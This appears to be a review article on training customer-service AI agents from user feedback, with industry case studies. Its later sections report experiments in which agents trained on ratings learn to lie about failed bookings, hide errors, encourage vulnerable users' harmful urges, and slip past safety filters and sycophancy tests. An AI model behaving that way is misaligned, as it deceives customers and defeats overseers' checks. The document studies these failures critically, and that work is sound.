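Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same request. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a refund in a test system, and a program gives the correct ones a reward of 1 and the others 0. If two succeed, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failed ones −1. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

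GRPO works with scores from a reward model or a checking program. It doesn't need the extra model that some other reinforcement learning methods use to predict the expected reward. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of updating models and finds that reinforcement learning during use adapts best to new knowledge but is sensitive to noisy rewards. Checks against records are therefore a better source of rewards than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

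| Method | Data it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | Checked conversations or corrected replies | The agent must learn a new task and good examples exist |
| DPO | A better and a worse answer to the same request | Reviewers can compare answers and the agent already does the task fairly well |
| ORPO | The same pairs as DPO | Computing power is short, or the agent must learn the task and the preference together |
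| KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | The company has many ratings and few pairs |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | Comparisons or ratings, and requests to practise on | The company wants to balance several goals and has staff to watch for reward hacking |
| GRPO | Repeatable requests and a score for every attempt | A program can check whether the task was done |

### Why the agent's own recent replies matter

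On-policy data comes from the version being trained. If engineers train version seven on version five's conversations, much of the training may address mistakes that version seven no longer makes, and the data won't include its new ones. Hancock and colleagues retrained their chatbot halfway through collecting feedback and saw a small benefit from the fresher feedback.

Reinforcement learning usually produces on-policy data because the current model writes new attempts. Fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and KTO can all run on old logs, which is cheaper and needs no test system. Li and colleagues also train on logged replies. To limit unwanted changes, they add a loss term that keeps the first adapter's behaviour close to the original model's.

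### Keeping earlier skills with replay

Training on recent conversations can damage skills that those conversations didn't use. If most of March's examples concern refunds, the agent may get worse at correcting passengers' names. Engineers can reduce this forgetting by mixing older examples into each training run, for instance 2,000 old conversations with 8,000 new ones. If they add too many old examples, though, the agent learns slowly from the new ones.

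When some important requests are rare, choosing old examples by request type works better than choosing at random. The examples also need checking against current policy. If the time limit for claiming a refund has dropped from thirty days to fourteen, a conversation from before the change would teach the agent the wrong rule.

In reinforcement learning, engineers can replay old requests by having the current model answer them, which keeps the data on-policy. A KL penalty also limits forgetting, but engineers normally calculate it on the requests in the training run, so it gives weaker protection to skills that those requests don't use.

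### Learning from one rating per conversation

GRPO needs several scored attempts at the same task, but a customer rates only the one they received. A low rating shows that the reply was poor, but not what a better one would be. Engineers can still use reinforcement learning by comparing the rating with ratings on other tasks, but then a good attempt at a hard request may look worse than a mediocre attempt at an easy one.

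Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested a way to get more from each rating:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's files before a task starts.
2. The agent delivers one result, and a simulated user returns one score and a comment.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking guide from the task, the result and the feedback.
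4. The current agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the saved files, without access to the feedback.
5. The frozen model marks each attempt three times against the guide and keeps the middle score.
6. GRPO updates the agent using the scores of the seven extra attempts.

The user's real rating anchors the marking guide but is not included in the GRPO group. The frozen model tends to mark more generously than the user, so mixing their scores would make the attempt the user rated look worse than it was. In a check of 100 tasks, 54 of the user-rated attempts deserved a clearly positive advantage, but mixing the scores gave 29 of those 54 a negative one.

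The team trained a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, on 1,800 AI research tasks and tested it on 200 new ones. The new method raised its score from 21.3 to 41.2 out of 100, compared with 36.95 for reinforcement learning on the single rated attempts. Giving that simpler method twice as many updates raised its score to 38.4. Using seven extra attempts without the real feedback raised the model's score to only 37.4, so most of the new method's advantage depended on that feedback. On office tasks, the new method scored 46.8 and the simpler one 44.5, up from 40.2. The model's average score on seven general tests stayed at 52.9 after the office training. The research training took 24 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 18 hours for the simpler method.

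Tan and colleagues also work out when it is worthwhile for an agent to make extra attempts and pick the one with the highest mark. The expected improvement in the best attempt has to exceed twice the largest marking error, not counting error that affects all the marks equally. In the 100 tasks, the average attempt was worth 29.9 points and the best of seven 60.1. The frozen model's top-marked attempts were worth 50.2 on average, or 44.1 when it had no real feedback to work from.

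Customer support would be harder because a customer may give top marks for a refund that never arrived, whereas the simulated user scored results against a hidden list of criteria. The researchers tested misleading comments, and the agent still improved when up to 80% of tasks were at risk of getting one. But they didn't alter the numerical scores, so the test doesn't cover a customer who rates a failure highly. The extra attempts would also need a test copy of the booking system and a simulated customer, who might not react as the real one did.

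### How JD.com combines purchases and corrections

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe LOFA, a method they developed with logs from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com. LOFA trains a model first on what customers bought and then on what they said.

The purchase stage uses 6,303 conversations that ended in a sale. The model receives the conversation, the customer's profile and the products the search returned, then ranks the products it would recommend. The reward is 1 if the purchased product comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. The reward keeps falling with rank and is zero if the product is not in the top ten. An invalid reply gets −1. GRPO compares five attempts for each conversation.

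The correction stage uses 7,437 individual turns, including some from conversations without a sale. A language model checks the customer's next message for four kinds of feedback: direct criticism, a requirement the agent should have guessed, a plain rejection, or a preference between products. It discards turns where the customer changed the subject or abandoned the task. About two-thirds of the remaining turns involve a requirement the agent should have guessed.

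LOFA then uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only what the agent had when it replied. The teacher also receives the original reply, the customer's later correction and an explanation of what went wrong. Suppose a customer asks for a toy, the agent suggests a building set and the customer writes "he's only two". The student writes a new reply without access to that message. At each step, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next word or part of a word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to consider the child's age without first being corrected.

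This is on-policy distillation, since the student writes its own replies and learns from a better-informed teacher model's assessment of them. A 200-token reply gives 200 comparisons with the teacher, whereas a purchase gives one reward per ranking.

The researchers tested several versions of the small model Qwen3-8B on conversations they had held back:

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Customer's issue resolved |
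|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Imitation of good conversations | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Corrections only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections (LOFA) | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Corrections, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |

Training on purchases mostly improved the rankings, while training on corrections mostly improved the replies. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on purchases first, but the results differ only slightly from training on corrections first.

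Imitation made the model much worse at resolving issues. The logs contained the agent's replies without the reasoning behind them, so the model learned to answer without reasoning. The untrained model resolved only 38.6% of issues with its reasoning turned off, which suggests that the missing reasoning caused most of the decline.

No customers saw the new replies. DeepSeek-V3.2, the language model that identified the issues in the logs, also judged whether the new replies resolved them. One of the paper's examples raises doubts about that judgment. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original reply listed sets from NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY that would arrive the next day. LOFA's reply recommended sets from the same two brands and offered express delivery. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed this reply, even though the offer was false if the sets were the same products.

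The purchase reward has a similar weakness because it counts a sale as a success even if the customer later returns the product. In the same example, the researchers treated the customer's silence and failure to buy as a complete rejection, but the customer might have bought the outfit elsewhere.

### Updating the agent without retraining

A company can also improve an agent by changing its instructions, documents or memory. Tablan and colleagues say this avoids the need for training equipment, the risk of forgetting, and a new round of evaluation and safety tests for every checkpoint. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating weights is losing the test results, security reviews and sign-offs that apply to one exact version. Changes to instructions still need testing because they can alter behaviour too, but they are easier to undo.

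Memory can also improve performance more than training does. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two on 109 tasks involving code, databases, apps and a simulated laboratory. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The original agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Training with GRPO raised this to 37.0%. The best memory method, which added records of earlier successful attempts to the agent's input, raised it to 49.4%. Using both training and memory raised it to 51.6%.

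In Tablan and colleagues' simulated bank, an agent that could search about 700 policy documents succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. Memory raised this to 10.3% when the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after a failure. The agent tried each of the 97 tasks four times. Memory made little difference on first attempts, so the gains came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback they gave the agent was always correct.

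Stored advice is useful only if the agent consults it. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B opened its stored skills less than 1% of the time, while the more capable GLM-5.2 did so 35% to 80% of the time. Mirtaheri and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-9B, but their software put the past attempts directly into the model's input. This may help explain why memory worked so well in their test but poorly on Tan and colleagues' research tasks.

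An agent can also learn bad habits quickly from its memory. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds without changing its weights, and tested its behaviour every ten rounds. The agent was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

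In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models hand-written memories of actions that had earned good feedback. On average, the models chose an action that harmed the customer or the business in 71.8% of cases, compared with 0% without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories only as reference reduced the figure to 51.4%. In Xie, Guo and colleagues' *MemEvoBench* (2026), biased user feedback generally made agents that already had misleading memories give unsafe advice more often.

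Some habits make an agent faster but less careful. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks, agents with memory increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, probably because it rewarded correct answers.

Even accurate memories can interfere with other work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule from one kind of programming task can enter the instructions for another through shared memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a memory system slightly lowered success on office tasks, from 24.5% to 22.3% for one model and from 30.5% to 29.7% for another, though it helped in some areas. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents that keep adding experiences without consolidating them can end up worse than they were without memory.

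*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that automatically revise their own memory components and prompts. Edits meant to fix one group of failures often broke other answers because all questions used the same components. At least half of the improvements that the systems accepted were no larger than the variation between repeated tests of an unchanged version. A harmful edit can therefore go unnoticed, even if it is easy to reverse.

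Memory works well for problems that recur in much the same form, provided someone can inspect and delete the entries. Retraining is more useful for general habits that the agent needs even when no stored case matches, such as checking a booking before promising money.

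## What loops in production have gained

Companies that run learning loops report better document search, more accurate replies, faster agents and less work for support staff. In most published cases, either trained support workers gave the feedback or engineers diagnosed users' complaints before changing anything. Few companies report whether their customers were better off.

### Four kinds of label at Airbnb

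Airbnb's agent drafts replies for support workers, who decide what to send. Zhao and colleagues had 40 of these workers label cases while serving customers in the United States. The customers wrote through a messaging channel where Airbnb aims to answer within hours, which left time for labelling. For each case, the agent offered two drafts in random order, and the worker recorded:

- which draft was better, and by how much;
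- whether they used it, and why;
- which of the documents behind the drafts were relevant;
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice.

Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000. Each kind of label typically took one to two minutes. The workers stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling.

Airbnb's staff had previously labelled old conversations offline, mostly in spreadsheets. Reviewers checked those labels and the ones made live against what the worker had told the customer. On a scale where 1 means no conflicts, agreement on document relevance was 0.436 for offline labels and 0.923 for live ones. Agreement on the preferred draft was 0.635 offline and 0.832 live. Live labels presumably agreed more because someone who has just solved a case remembers which documents helped.

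Timing mattered most for labels about missing knowledge. In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, agreement on these labels was 76.5% when workers recorded them during the case and 63.9% when they did so afterwards. The other labels were about as good either way, so a busy live chat team could record those after the customer has left.

After a language model had filtered out inconsistent labels, Airbnb retrained the models that find documents, rank them and write the drafts:

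| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of relevant documents in the first 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision: share of the first eight results that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the agent and a human cited, divided by the number that either cited. Support workers judged response correctness, which covers facts and policy.

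Offline labels alone produced 40% to 70% of each gain. The test also favoured the live labels, because the researchers tested every version on the most recent tenth of the live-labelled cases. The same workers, using the same labelling tool, therefore supplied both the live training labels and the test answers.

In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new version's drafts 60% of the time and the old version's 33% of the time. Support workers' use of the drafts rose by only 4.5%. A worker can prefer the new draft and still have to write the reply themselves. The paper gives no matching figure for offline labels.

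### Preferred drafts and drafts that workers used

Zhao and colleagues tested this difference directly. They trained one version on drafts that workers had rated better or significantly better than the alternative, and another only on those preferred drafts that workers had also used:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Preferred drafts | 0.766 | 0.109 |
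| Preferred drafts that workers used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made the agent seem much more helpful, but its citations got worse. For example, a worker might prefer the warmer of two drafts about a cancelled stay, but notice that it relies on the wrong policy and write a new reply. Training on that preference still pushes the agent to write like the warmer draft. Keeping only drafts that workers used removes this example from the training data.

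The helpfulness score probably exaggerates the benefit of training on preferences. It combines GPT-4's judgments with the output of a model trained to predict which reply Airbnb's own experts would prefer. An agent trained on support workers' preferences should get a high score even if its answers are no more useful to customers.

Mixing older labels in with new ones, known as replay, also protected the agent's earlier skills without making it worse at current work. Compared with training on new labels alone, it raised precision by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones.

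The labels helped the weaker model much more, raising helpfulness from 0.379 to 0.606 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. A company that starts with a strong model may therefore gain much less than Airbnb did.

The pilot was short and covered only English. Zhao and colleagues leave CSAT and resolution time to future work, so their results show that support workers got better drafts, but not whether customers were more satisfied.

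### Tracing complaints at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo, is available to more than 30,000 employees, and about 800 use it each week. Over three months, Shukla and colleagues collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings, then looked for the step that had caused each complaint.

NVInfo's router first sends each question to one of seven specialised components. An employee who asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada offers got no answer because the router chose the public holidays component instead of the company policies one. The team found 26 such routing errors, or 5.25% of the complaints. It estimated that errors in rewording questions, like the "RESS planning team" mistake, made up about 3.2%. The team based that estimate on reading 250 complaints, but it reports finding ten such errors among them, which is 4%.

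To find more routing errors, the team asked a language model to flag misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which only 32 had actually been misrouted. The other 108, or 77%, were false alarms, though the paper describes the model as detecting errors "at a rate of 77%". Without human checks, the team would have trained the router on these false corrections.

The team used the 32 real errors and 729 other examples to train and test a router with 8 billion weights, which replaced one with 70 billion. Training raised the smaller router's score from 14% to 96%, the same as the larger one's, and it took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The score is weak evidence that the errors went away, since a router that got all 32 wrong and the other 729 right would also score about 96%. The question about Canada did reach the right component afterwards.

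For rewording, the engineers had only four suitable errors. They had a large model write 5,000 practice examples based on them, then trained a small model on most of these and tested it on the rest. The small model was 77.5% accurate, compared with 73.8% for the larger model it replaced, and the average time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The test and training questions were based on the same four errors, so results might differ on real questions.

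Fixing both problems perfectly would have addressed only about one complaint in twelve. Shukla and colleagues suspect most of the rest came from problems in finding documents, ranking them or writing the answer. The clearest gain from the update was a faster and cheaper assistant. They don't report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-down ratings afterward.

Diagnosis can also show a company where training is worthwhile. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, studied a customer service agent whose search included the right help article in its top 50 results 97% of the time but put it first only 56% of the time. Using a different language model to choose the answer changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Retraining the ranking model raised accuracy on 200 held-back conversations from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four conversations. Keeping the old ranking model and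 instead training the model that makes the final choice raised accuracy to 90.5%.

After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new agent's sampled conversations accurate, compared with 79.0% for the system it replaced. The new agent also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures.

### Intercom's figures for Fin

In 2026, Intercom replaced the Anthropic model that wrote most of Fin's answers with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. The company has since renamed itself Fin (Roche, 2026, *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*). The following figures are the company's own. Those for Apex 1.0 come from benchmarks it gave to VentureBeat, and the others come from its product page.

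| Model | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% of issues resolved | 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Apex 2.0 | 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) | Apex 1.0 |
| Apex Flash 2.0, for phone calls | 46% fewer hallucinations, 24% faster answers | The previous Flash model |
| Apex for Procedures, for tasks with several steps | 15% more confirmed resolutions, 37% fewer hallucinations | Claude Sonnet 5 |

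The percentages for later models are probably relative. On another page, Fin describes Apex 1.0's lead of two percentage points as a "2.8% higher resolution rate". If customers had confirmed 30 of every 100 answers from Apex 1.0, an 8.6% increase would bring the number to about 33.

Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* also reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Intercom chose this example and calls it the largest jump it has seen from a single improvement, so gains at other businesses are likely to be smaller.

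It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning from customers. Intercom wouldn't tell VentureBeat which openly available model it built Apex 1.0 on. Apex 2.0 combined new training data with a stronger starting model, and the company doesn't separate their effects.

In early 2026, before Apex came out, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, described on the podcast Chain of Thought how the company trained its agents. Intercom had built a "resolution model" to predict whether a customer would consider an issue resolved. The reward in reinforcement learning combined these predictions with scores for length, formatting and other qualities. The agents trained offline, so the reward used predicted customer reactions instead of real ones.

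Intercom first tests a new model on past cases, including every hallucination that a business has reported. It then compares the old and new versions in an A/B test, which assigns customers to one or the other at random. Reid says Intercom checks both assumed and confirmed resolutions because it doesn't want to build a "deflection machine" that gets customers to leave. If assumed resolutions rose from 4,000 to 4,400 while confirmed ones stayed at 1,400, the falling ratio of confirmed to assumed resolutions would be a warning that the extra 400 customers may have given up.

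Confirmed resolutions can also be misleading. Reid says slower answers almost always lead to more confirmed resolutions, perhaps because customers think the agent has worked harder. A model that writes longer answers could therefore look better just because it takes more time. This can't explain Apex 1.0's lead, since Intercom says Apex answers faster than the models it beat.

*Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes how the company trained the model that finds documents for Fin on about two million customer questions. Documents counted as good examples if Fin had used them in its answer and a language model had scored them highly. These labels did not directly use customers' reactions, although Reid later described the search model as trained heavily on those reactions.

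In offline tests, the search ranked every relevant document above every irrelevant one for 72% of questions, up from 46%. For businesses that had not allowed Intercom to train on their data, the share rose from 41% to 65%, so the model had learned more than the details of particular help centres. Two A/B tests then found higher resolution rates, and differences that large would arise by chance alone less than 1% of the time. Patel withholds the size of the increase "for competitive reasons", so outsiders can't tell whether it was large enough to matter.

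### A controlled test at T-Tech

The strongest field evidence comes from T-Tech, a company whose support workers handle requests such as credit applications and changes to customers' details. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to use the same internal software as these workers.

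The agent first learned by imitating recorded sessions. It then suggested actions, and workers accepted or corrected them. Their decisions trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate whether each important action was correct. In the final stage, the agent carried out an action only if the critic's score was high enough, and otherwise handed control to a worker.

T-Tech ran two A/B tests with about 15,000 customers in each group. The agent cut workers' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds, compared with support by humans alone. The version that suggested actions to workers cut it from 125 to 105 seconds compared with an older scripted chatbot. Workers rated how correctly each issue had been resolved without knowing which system had handled it, and there was no statistically significant difference in the ratings in either test.

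The agent completed 45% of sessions without help. Like Intercom's assumed resolutions, that figure includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying. A customer who wrote again later started a new session.

An offline experiment measured how much the workers' corrections contributed, which the live tests don't show because they measure the whole system. Training on 170,000 recorded actions gave 71.3% accuracy on ordinary cases and 14.9% on cases where workers had rejected the agent's suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrections raised accuracy on the rejected cases to 25.7% and left accuracy on ordinary cases almost unchanged at 71.1%. With the same corrections but only 40,000 recorded actions, accuracy fell to 59.1% on ordinary cases and 20.0% on rejected ones, another sign that new feedback works best alongside plenty of older data.

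Even trained staff give noisy feedback. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections reflected a worker's preference or an optional step. Training on preferences between accepted and rejected actions brought no improvement, and they suspect these noisy rejections were part of the reason. Workers accepted 87% of the agent's suggested clicks but only 51% of its messages to customers, where tone and wording matter more.

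T-Tech's own employees ran the study, but random assignment and blind ratings make its results more convincing than a comparison of service before and after an update. The results show that the company saved time without a detectable loss of correctness, but they don't include customers' opinions of the service.

### Customer ratings at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a live A/B test at Nubank in which the bank's card management agent had a self-service rate 4.9 percentage points higher than its card delivery agent. The card management agent's transactional Net Promoter Score, a measure of customers' opinions that can range from −100 to 100, was 36.69 points higher.

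Nubank developed the card management agent by testing versions on simulated customers and fixing the problems it found, without retraining on customers' ratings. Gupta and colleagues also report consistent gains in satisfaction across five Nubank agents, which staff improved partly by repeatedly revising the agents' instructions. A company can therefore raise customer satisfaction without using ratings as a reward.

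The size of the gain is less certain, because managing a card and waiting for one to arrive are different problems. A customer whose card is late may give a low score even if the agent responds well.

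## Why rewarding satisfaction can teach an agent to mislead

An agent can earn good ratings by solving the customer's problem, but also by flattering the customer, giving false reassurance or not mentioning a failure. Its replies vary from one conversation to the next, and some happen to make things sound better than they are. If customers rate those replies higher, each training update makes them more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone.

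Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not want. One common form is sycophancy, where the agent flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. Another is hiding a failure, which matters most when customers can't watch the agent carry out its tasks.

### The incentive to hide a failed booking

Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel room and the booking system returns an error. If the agent admits this, the customer gives a thumbs-up 20% of the time. If it claims the room is booked, the customer gives a thumbs-up 90% of the time when they don't know the claim is false, and 5% of the time after they find out.

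Let q be the share of customers who find out before they rate. The false claim earns a thumbs-up at this rate:

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.90 − 0.85q

This is higher than the 0.20 for honesty unless q is more than 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%. In practice q is likely to be far lower, because customers usually rate a chat within minutes and may not discover a missing reservation until they reach the hotel.

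If 10% of customers find out in time, the agent gets a thumbs-up for the false claim 81.5% of the time, which is 0.615 more thumbs-ups per failed booking than it gets for being honest. If the company audits 5% of conversations at random and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever it detects a false claim, the penalty must exceed 0.615 / 0.05, or about 12 thumbs-ups, to cancel this advantage. If the auditors miss half of the false claims they examine, the penalty must be about 25 thumbs-ups.

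The company can also check every claimed booking against the system's log, which lowers the penalty needed to just over 0.6 thumbs-ups. Better service after a failure lowers it too. If the agent admits the error and finds another room, and half of customers then give a thumbs-up, the penalty needed with 5% audits falls to about six thumbs-ups.

### Why stronger training widens the gap

Ratings are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for good service. Early in training, ratings and service often improve together, because clearer and more polite replies improve both. Once the agent has made those improvements, the easiest way to raise ratings further may be to write replies that only seem better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

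The booking example shows how quickly this can happen. In theory, an agent trained as far as the KL penalty allows gives each reply with a probability proportional to p × e^(r/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty, p is the starting model's probability of giving that reply, and r is the reply's average reward. Suppose the starting model falsely claims success in 1% of failed bookings, 10% of customers find out before rating, and nobody audits:

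| Strength of the penalty (β) | False claims after a failed booking | Thumbs-up rate after a failed booking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 71% |
| 0.05 | More than 99.9% | 81% |

Real training doesn't reach these exact figures, but the pattern is important. With a strong penalty, the incentive to lie has almost no visible effect. As the penalty weakens, the same incentive comes to dominate the agent's behavior, and a manager who sees only the ratings will think the agent is improving.

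Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observed a similar split in a simulated shop. Their chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose one product or none, and judged which of two conversations provided better service. The researchers trained the chatbot on these judgments and separately scored each customer's outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price.

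As training continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models had 8K resolution, when none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then changed when the simulated customer gave its judgment. In the new version, it first learned how the purchase had turned out. Training on these later judgments raised satisfaction and the purchase score together. The researchers tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who shopped for products with features the researchers had specified:

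| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on later judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots using only a survey at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference. The participants weren't spending their own money and chose from a few fixed questions, so the size of the effect in a real shop is uncertain. But many businesses can use the remedy. A travel company, for example, can ask for a rating after check-in, when nearly every customer knows whether the booking was real.

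### An agent that learned to lie about bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an agent would learn such behaviour from ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then put it through repeated rounds of training:

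1. The agent talks with simulated users, each with a new opening situation.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and scores the agent's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software labels the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the agent on these labels, and the new version starts the next round.

The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total:

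| Setting | The situation | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Every booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
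| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did anything harmful, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It also spread to other situations. An agent trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on them.

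Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some rated harmful encouragement highly, while the rest preferred sound advice. The agent could read notes about each user, which described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It treated vulnerable users almost as badly as it did when they were common. In a post about the experiment, the researchers suggest that the number of examples involving vulnerable users may matter more than their share. At a company with 50,000 rated conversations a month, 2% would be 1,000 examples.

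The agent learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of each group, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned even faster. When the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, the agent had to rely on what users said later. It then made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

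### Safety data, filters and tests that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in examples from two public collections of safe and unsafe replies. These did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The added examples didn't cover the situations where bad behaviour earned high ratings.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with detailed principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

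In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and nearly all of them by the end. The agent still learned from the borderline conversations that passed. In these, slightly permissive replies earned better ratings than cautious ones, and the agent became even more permissive. A company can therefore remove every plainly harmful example and still train an agent to behave harmfully.

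In the booking setting, the filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter stopped the agent from learning to claim that the booking had succeeded. Instead, the agent learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let these replies through. The simulated error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after a failure, which may have made this tactic easier for the agent to find.

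Standard tests missed most of the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another answer. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more after the user says they like it. The trained agents scored about the same on these tests as the original model, and so did the agent that targeted 2% of users. Agents trained with added safety data sometimes scored better than the original, even though they still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

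The test questions didn't include the notes that triggered the behaviour. In reply to a reader of the post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the notes would reveal much more sycophancy, but they had not yet tried it. Tests of a support agent should therefore include the customer histories and stored memories it uses in live conversations, as well as tasks in which a tool fails.

Reading the agent's reasoning was not a reliable check either. The researchers asked the agent to write out its reasoning before replying, and there it usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In the booking setting, doing this stopped the agent from inventing confirmations, but it still didn't mention the error.

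### How far the experiment applies to real agents

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. A language model supplied the ratings, and the researchers designed the situations so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the agent more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that the 2% result means it could do so even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings like these.

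The argument is most convincing for bookings. Even careful customers can believe a false confirmation, because they can't see the agent's tools. It is less clear how quickly an agent would learn from real ratings, which are much scarcer and less consistent than the simulated ones.

The experiment also used satisfaction as the only reward, which is like having no audits and no penalty in the booking example. A company that checks every claimed booking against its records changes the incentive, so the results don't show that an agent trained on both satisfaction and accuracy would learn to lie.

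Llama-3-8B is small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three Gemma 2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small compared with today's leading models. They argue that the problem comes from the feedback and that better training methods would exploit that feedback more effectively. An earlier version of their experiment, which used a different method and trained only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results. A larger model might resist more because of better safety training, or it might be better at recognising which users it can mislead. Their experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

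The researchers did not test the agents on real users because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training models on ratings from real people could lead the models to mislead those people on factual and coding questions. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users involved a much larger model than any in these studies.

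### Why people like agreeable answers

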